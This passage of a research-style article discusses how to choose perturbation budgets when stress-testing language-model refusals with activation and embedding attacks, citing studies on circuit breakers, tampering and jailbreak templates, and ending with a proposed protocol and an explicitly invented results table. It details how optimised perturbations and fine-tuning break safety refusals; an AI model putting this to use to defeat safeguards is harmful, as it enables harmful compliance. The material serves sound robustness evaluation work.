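A sharp transition is visible only if a study tests closely spaced perturbation sizes around it. The table lists the sizes at which each study measured compliance or refusal, excluding unperturbed runs.

| Study | Sizes tested | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, L2 attack | 6% of the norm | 100 |
| Jiang and colleagues, L-infinity attack | 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of the largest coordinate | 24 |
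| Jiang and colleagues, fixed direction | 3%, 6%, 12% and 24% of the norm | 24 |
| Gu and colleagues | 100% of the norm | 100 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, full sweep | Eight, from 25% to 200% of the norm | 1, with 1,000 directions |
| *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* | Four strengths | 22 |
| *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* | 18 strengths | 200 |

The experiment with the finest grid tests 18 perturbation strengths, scaled to how strongly the concept is normally active rather than to the activation norm. Its results are changes in an average refusal score, so they don't show how suddenly each refusal fails.

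*Look Before You Steer* (2026) comes closer to measuring a critical radius, though for pushes towards refusal. It tests eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and records, for each autoencoder feature, the strength needed to raise the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. If a feature never produces this increase, the paper records the strength needed as greater than 20. It also excludes incoherent answers. However, the recorded strength reflects a feature's average effect on 100 prompts, not the point at which the answer to one prompt changes.

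None of these experiments measures how often an optimised attack succeeds against an ordinary model at closely spaced budgets. On Qwen2.5-7B, targeted attacks succeeded 23% of the time at a budget of 6% of the norm and 74% of the time at 100%. Even if the two attacks were otherwise identical, these results would fit either a gradual rise with a log-spread of about 2 or a sudden jump anywhere in that seventeenfold range of budgets.

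## Which budget makes a fair stress test?

The right perturbation budget depends on the purpose of the test. At any budget, a success rate means little unless the attack was strong, the perturbed model still worked, and the experimenter tested enough requests.

### Is the attack strong enough?

The true success rate at budget ε is the share of requests for which at least one perturbation of size ε or less produces harmful compliance. A perturbation that meets a limit of 3% also meets a limit of 6%, so every request that breaks at 3% also breaks at 6%. The true rate therefore can't fall as the budget grows. This holds for any norm, layer or model, as long as the judge and the method of choosing each next token stay the same. If the measured rate falls, either the optimiser missed perturbations within the budget, or it found ones that lowered its loss without producing harmful answers.

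For example, in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered a photograph so that models that read both images and text would comply with harmful requests. They used an L-infinity limit on the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe.

| Largest change to a pixel value | LLaVA-1.5, HarmBench | LLaVA-1.5, AdvBench | InstructBLIP, HarmBench | InstructBLIP, AdvBench |
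|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.0% | 52.1% | 76.0% | 70.4% |
| 32 | 70.5% | 57.9% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| 64 | 80.5% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| 255 | 64.0% | 66.9% | 81.5% | 82.9% |

With a limit of 255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any image, including the one that the search found at a limit of 64. The true success rate for LLaVA-1.5 on HarmBench at 255 is therefore at least 80.5%, not 64.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that very strong perturbations may overfit, and so work on the texts used in the optimisation but less well on new requests. Chance may also have played a part. At a fixed limit of 32, success on the same benchmark was 73% after 2,000 steps, 58% after 3,000 and 76.5% after 4,000. Because results vary this much, a single run per budget can't show where success peaks.

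An experimenter can reduce the problem by starting each search from the best perturbation found at the next smaller budget. They can also count a request that breaks at one budget as broken at every larger one, so the curve never falls. The uncorrected curve is still worth publishing because its dips show how unreliable the search was.

A rising curve can also come from a weak attack, so Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget until the attack always succeeds. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applied their checklist to a published defence for image classifiers. In the defence's own evaluation, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by twice its full range, and the success rate sometimes fell as the budget grew. A better attack, which could change each pixel by at most a quarter of its range, made the classifier give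 a chosen wrong answer 92% of the time.

Something similar happened with a defence for language models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) trained models to divert their hidden states when a harmful answer begins to form. In one test, an attack optimised the vectors that enter the first layer, with no limit on their size, and rarely succeeded. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious because unlimited attacks on continuous values had reached success rates of 100% in other fields. They repeated the test with a different optimiser and a more sensible starting point. They then also generated an answer every five steps and counted the attack on a request as successful if any of the 20 answers was harmful.

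| Attack on the input vectors | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The final rise comes partly from giving the attacker 20 attempts per request, but the first rise needed no extra computation. Both models and the unlimited budget stayed the same throughout, so the original figures were low mostly because the search was poor.

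Jiang and colleagues attacked the same Llama model at 6% of the norm and failed on all 60 requests. The two results are compatible because their attack had a tight limit at a middle layer, while the other attack had no limit at the input. But the first evaluation of this model was very misleading, so zero successes with a single PGD setting is weak evidence of robustness.

### Did the attack break the refusal or the model?

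A matched random control should use pushes of the same length as the attack's, at the same layer and tokens, with the same judge and number of tries. If a random push has a 5% chance of success, three independent tries have a 14% chance of at least one success. An attack with three restarts would therefore look better than a control with one try even if its directions were no better than random.

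The perturbed model should also still answer harmless questions coherently. Otherwise, the attack's success rate might be low only because the model can no longer write anything useful. This check is especially important for models with circuit breakers, which are meant to make the model produce nonsense in response to harmful requests. If such a model produces nonsense under attack, the defence may be working, or the perturbation may have left the model unable to write coherently. Its answers to harmless questions would help show which.

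In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues copied hidden states from an altered model into the original and checked whether the answers were coherent. They used a fixed rule based on length, vocabulary and repetition, and 98% to 100% of the answers passed. They don't report the same check for their PGD attacks. A rule like this catches gibberish but not fluent wrong answers, so questions with known answers make a better test.

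Coherence is harder to test when the optimiser finds a separate perturbation for each request. One option is to add each perturbation to a harmless question with the same number of tokens. This probably overstates the damage a little, because each perturbation was tuned to different text.

### How many requests are enough?

Several of the sweeps described earlier used only 24 requests. If a model's true failure rate were 12%, a test of 24 requests would still find no failures about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the same 5% standard, zero failures in 100 requests rule out a rate above 3%, and zero failures in 300 rule out a rate above 1%.

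Comparing two models takes more requests than most studies have used. To detect a difference between success rates of 10% and 20% with 80% probability, an experimenter needs about 200 requests per model if the two sets are independent. Testing both models on the same requests usually helps, because a paired test uses only the requests on which the results differ. In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, for example, steering at 6% broke 16 of 60 requests on Qwen2.5-7B, including all 8 that the random push broke. Chance would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time if the results are treated as independent samples, but only 0.8% of the time under the paired test.

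### No limit at all

An attacker who has downloaded a model can change anything in it, so a limit on perturbation size doesn't reflect any real obstacle. Fine-tuning is often easier than perturbing activations. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained with eight methods to forget hazardous biology knowledge. For six of the methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples restored more than 25 percentage points of accuracy on a test of that knowledge.

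If the perturbation has no limit, every model fails, so the test can't be used to distinguish a robust refusal from a fragile one. Schwinn and Geisler's final attack also succeeded on every request against Llama 2, Vicuna and an ordinary Mistral model. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that defences are trivial to break if the attacker may do anything. Schwinn and Geisler describe unlimited attacks as a sanity check, and as unrealistically strong for models whose weights are private.

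For downloadable models, it makes more sense to limit the damage to the model's abilities and the resources the attack uses than to limit the perturbation's norm. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against tampering, measures both harmfulness and general ability after each attack. An experimenter could do the same for activation attacks and report the highest success rate among those that lower the model's score on an ability test by no more than, say, five points.

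### Limits based on what prompts can do

If people can use a model only by typing prompts, a failure at a hidden state that no prompt comes close to producing may be weak evidence about the real risk. This is the best argument for basing the budget on distances between real hidden states, although the experimenter still has to decide how close a perturbed state must be to a real one.

Even an accurate measurement of how far jailbreaks move a hidden state leaves a wide range of possible budgets. Suppose that known jailbreaks typically move it by 30% of its norm. An optimiser with a 30% budget could choose the best direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, while someone writing a jailbreak can't steer the hidden state that precisely. In the linear approximation, a moderately lucky random push of 30% has the same effect as a targeted push of about 0.5%. Jailbreaks presumably fall between these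 extremes, since their writers keep the prompts that work. A fair budget for simulating them could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 30%.

Limiting a perturbation's direction as well as its length would narrow this range. The experimenter could allow only combinations of the shifts that known jailbreaks produce, or use a Mahalanobis limit based on real prompts. But a new kind of jailbreak might move the hidden state in a direction that none of the old ones used.

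Che and colleagues offer a reason to test perturbations beyond what known prompts can produce. Engineers design buildings to withstand several times the expected load, and safety tests could likewise apply more stress than a deployed model is likely to face. This is a good argument for a safety margin, but it doesn't establish how large the margin should be. Engineers know roughly how much weight a floor will have to carry, whereas the equivalent for a language model, how far jailbreaks move its hidden states, is mostly unmeasured.

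### Small budgets that random pushes don't break

Jiang and colleagues use a small relative budget at which random pushes have little effect, so a high success rate for targeted pushes suggests that the model is weak in particular directions. Such a budget works well for comparing an altered model with its original.

However, this is a very loose rule for choosing the budget, because random pushes usually fail even at sizes far larger than a targeted push needs to succeed. The rule would allow 1%, 6% or perhaps 30%, and a model that passes at 1% could fail at 30%.

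Small budgets can also produce too few successful attacks to rank models, as happened with three of the four aligned models in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Small budgets are still useful as a warning test, since a high success rate would be alarming.

### The budget that best predicts other attacks

If a latent attack is meant to warn of failures that nobody has found yet, researchers could choose the budget whose results best predict the success of other attacks. The most relevant evidence comes from Che and colleagues, who compared five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models, made up of checkpoints from the eight forgetting methods plus one publicly released model. Their latent attack added perturbations at layer 5 to the tokens of a fixed introductory line, under an L2 limit, and the same perturbations had to work for every question.

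Models that regained more knowledge under the latent attack also tended to regain more under the best prompt attack. The latent attack also needed little compute, with 600 forward and 600 backward passes, compared with 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes for GCG, a common prompt attack. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompt attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks.

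Several other results limit what this says about activation budgets:

- The 65 models aren't independent, because most are checkpoints from the same few training runs.
- The latent attack predicted a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute only weakly, while pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted it fairly well.
- Among the best five sets of three predictors, two included the attack on input embeddings and none included the latent attack.
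- In a separate test of jailbreaks on nine models, tampering attacks showed no clear correlation with the standard prompt attacks, although they did track a private attack that works over several turns of conversation.

Even if a stress test correctly predicts which models are weaker, it may not predict how often they will fail. For the model trained with the circuit-breaker method to forget hazardous knowledge, the best prompt attack raised accuracy on that knowledge from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so it rarely underestimates what prompt attacks can do, but it often overestimates it by a lot.

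In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) attacked 33 models with six methods, trying 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and then looked for faster tests that would predict the results. Success rates from an attack on the input embeddings had a linear correlation of 0.87 with those from the full set of attacks. But asking the harmful question unaltered, which amounts to a perturbation budget of zero, best predicted how the models would rank, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

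This result held only with enough requests. Robust models rarely answer a plain harmful question, so many of them score exactly zero when there are fewer than 50 requests. In that case, the embedding attack ranked models better than plain questions did. It also took about 5 seconds per request, compared with 29 minutes for the full set of attacks. A latent attack may be a useful quick test even when it isn't the best predictor.

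None of this identifies the most predictive budget. Che and colleagues tested only one L2 limit and did not publish its size. Anyone who compares several budgets will also have to check the chosen one on new models and new attacks, because with ten budgets and a handful of models, one budget is likely to predict well by luck.

### No single budget

The remaining option is to test many budgets and publish the whole curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) did this for image classifiers because results at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect how a model behaves. The same reason applies equally to activations. Two models' curves can cross, as the log-normal curves did earlier, and a single budget then shows only one of the two rankings.

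A similar reversal has appeared in real language models, though with a budget for prompts instead of perturbations. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model would produce a harmful answer by following the most likely continuations of each prompt. For plain harmful requests, this probability was much higher for Mistral-7B (0.211) than for Qwen2.5-7B (0.004). When the attacker could choose the best of 18 jailbreak templates, it was higher for Qwen (0.907) than for Mistral (0.782).

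The ordinary success rate would not have shown either difference. Both models refused every request when there was no jailbreak and they always chose the most likely next token. The success rate rose to 100% for both when the attack used 18 templates and sampled many answers for each. A single budget also hides differences between models if it is so small that no model fails or so large that all of them do.

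A curve is harder to compare than a number, so researchers often summarise it by the median critical radius, the size at which half of the requests break. This avoids choosing a budget, but one weakness is that the result depends on the optimiser. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found perturbations with a median size of 1.15 for a defended classifier of handwritten digits, almost two thirds smaller than the 3.24 an earlier attack had needed for the same classifier.

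The median also doesn't show how easily the most fragile refusals break. Suppose that model A has a median radius of 4% of the norm and a log-spread of 0.3, while model B has a median of 6% and a log-spread of 1.2. A tenth of model B's refusals break at 1.3% of the norm, whereas breaking a tenth of model A's takes 2.7%. An auditor worried about rare failures would prefer model A despite its lower median, so reports should give the tenth percentile alongside the median.

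If fewer than half of the refusals break at any tested budget, we know only that the median exceeds the largest size tested. Leaving the unbroken requests out of the calculation would make the most robust models look fragile.

### Matching the budget to the purpose

These arguments conflict less once the purpose is clear. The table gives a reasonable match for the main uses.

| Purpose | Budget | What to report |
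|---|---|---|
| Model an attacker who has the weights | No norm limit, but the answers must stay useful | Success rate, loss of general ability and cost of the attack |
| Model an attacker who can only write prompts | A range based on how far known jailbreaks move hidden states, with limited directions | Failures, each followed up with prompt attacks |
| Train a more robust model | The value that works best against attacks not used in training | Perturbation lengths reached, and results at several multiples of the budget |
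| Audit an altered model against its original | A small relative budget, with the same absolute size for both models | Difference between the models, with random controls and both models' norms |
| Compare unrelated models | A wide range of relative budgets | Whole curve, with the median and tenth percentile of the critical radius |

The predictive approach suits developers who need a quick test during training. They can run the full set of attacks on a few checkpoints, find the budget that best predicts the results, and use it to screen the rest. They still need to run the full set on the final model, because training may have changed how well the quick test predicts the results.

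The whole curve is the best choice for comparing unrelated models. It takes more work than a test at one budget, but it includes the result for any single budget a reader might prefer.

### A reporting protocol

To compare unrelated models, the most demanding case, the protocol below combines the practices discussed so far. It is not an established standard. Its numbers are sensible starting points, but no study has shown them to be optimal.

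1. Use an L2 limit on each prompt token, with a separate vector for each token, and leave the generated answer unperturbed. Exclude tokens with activations more than ten times as long as the median. Report the typical number of perturbed tokens.
2. Choose the layers in advance, for example those a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Perturb one layer at a time and report all three results, not just the worst.
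3. At each layer, measure the median L2 norm of the tokens across at least 1,000 ordinary prompts. Publish this norm, so that others can convert the relative budgets into absolute ones.
4. Test budgets of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64% of the median norm, along with an unperturbed run. Where success rises steeply between two neighbouring budgets, add three more between them.
5. At each budget, run 100 steps of PGD with a step size of ε/10. Start once from zero, once from a random point, and once from the best perturbation at the next smaller budget. Repeat the search with 200 steps on 50 of the requests, and use the longer search throughout if it breaks noticeably more of them. Record how long the perturbations actually were.
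6. Run the attack once with no limit. If it doesn't break almost every request, improve the optimiser before drawing conclusions from the smaller budgets.
7. Run a random control with the same lengths, tokens and number of tries. Add a second control drawn with the covariance of real hidden states.
8. Test the perturbations on harmless questions with known answers.
9. Generate one answer per search, always choosing the most likely next token, and sort the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and incoherent text. Have people check about 100 of the judge's decisions, including some answers it rated as safe.
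10. Use at least 200 harmful requests, and the same ones for every model. Give a 95% interval for each success rate, and use a paired test to compare models.

Step 4 spaces the budgets logarithmically because critical radii can differ between requests by a factor of ten or more. The extra budgets are needed because doubling is too coarse to show how abrupt a jump is. If every refusal broke somewhere between 4% and 8%, the coarse grid would give the same result whether the critical radii had a log-spread of 0.2 or were all exactly 6%.

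The computing time is manageable for small models. Eight budgets, 200 requests and three starts make 4,800 searches per layer. If each search took 5 seconds, as Beyer and colleagues' embedding attack did on models with up to about 10 billion parameters, each layer would take under seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. The extra budgets and the controls would add to this.

The table uses invented numbers to show what part of the result might look like for one layer of the illustrative model, where the median norm is 50. The model refuses all 200 requests when unperturbed.

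| Budget | L2 limit per token | Harmful compliance | 95% interval | Random control | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1% to 5% | 0 of 200 | 98% |
| 2% | 1 | 22 of 200 (11%) | 7% to 16% | 0 of 200 | 98% |
| 4% | 2 | 96 of 200 (48%) | 41% to 55% | 0 of 200 | 97% |
| 8% | 4 | 170 of 200 (85%) | 79% to 89% | 0 of 200 | 93% |
| 16% | 8 | 192 of 200 (96%) | 92% to 98% | 2 of 200 | 71% |

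Interpolating between the rows on a logarithmic scale gives a median critical radius of about 4.2% of the norm and a tenth percentile of about 1.9%. At 8%, the attack breaks most refusals, but the model still answers nearly all harmless questions correctly, so general damage can't explain the failures. At 16%, the damage is considerable, so the success rate is a weaker measure of how firmly the model refuses.
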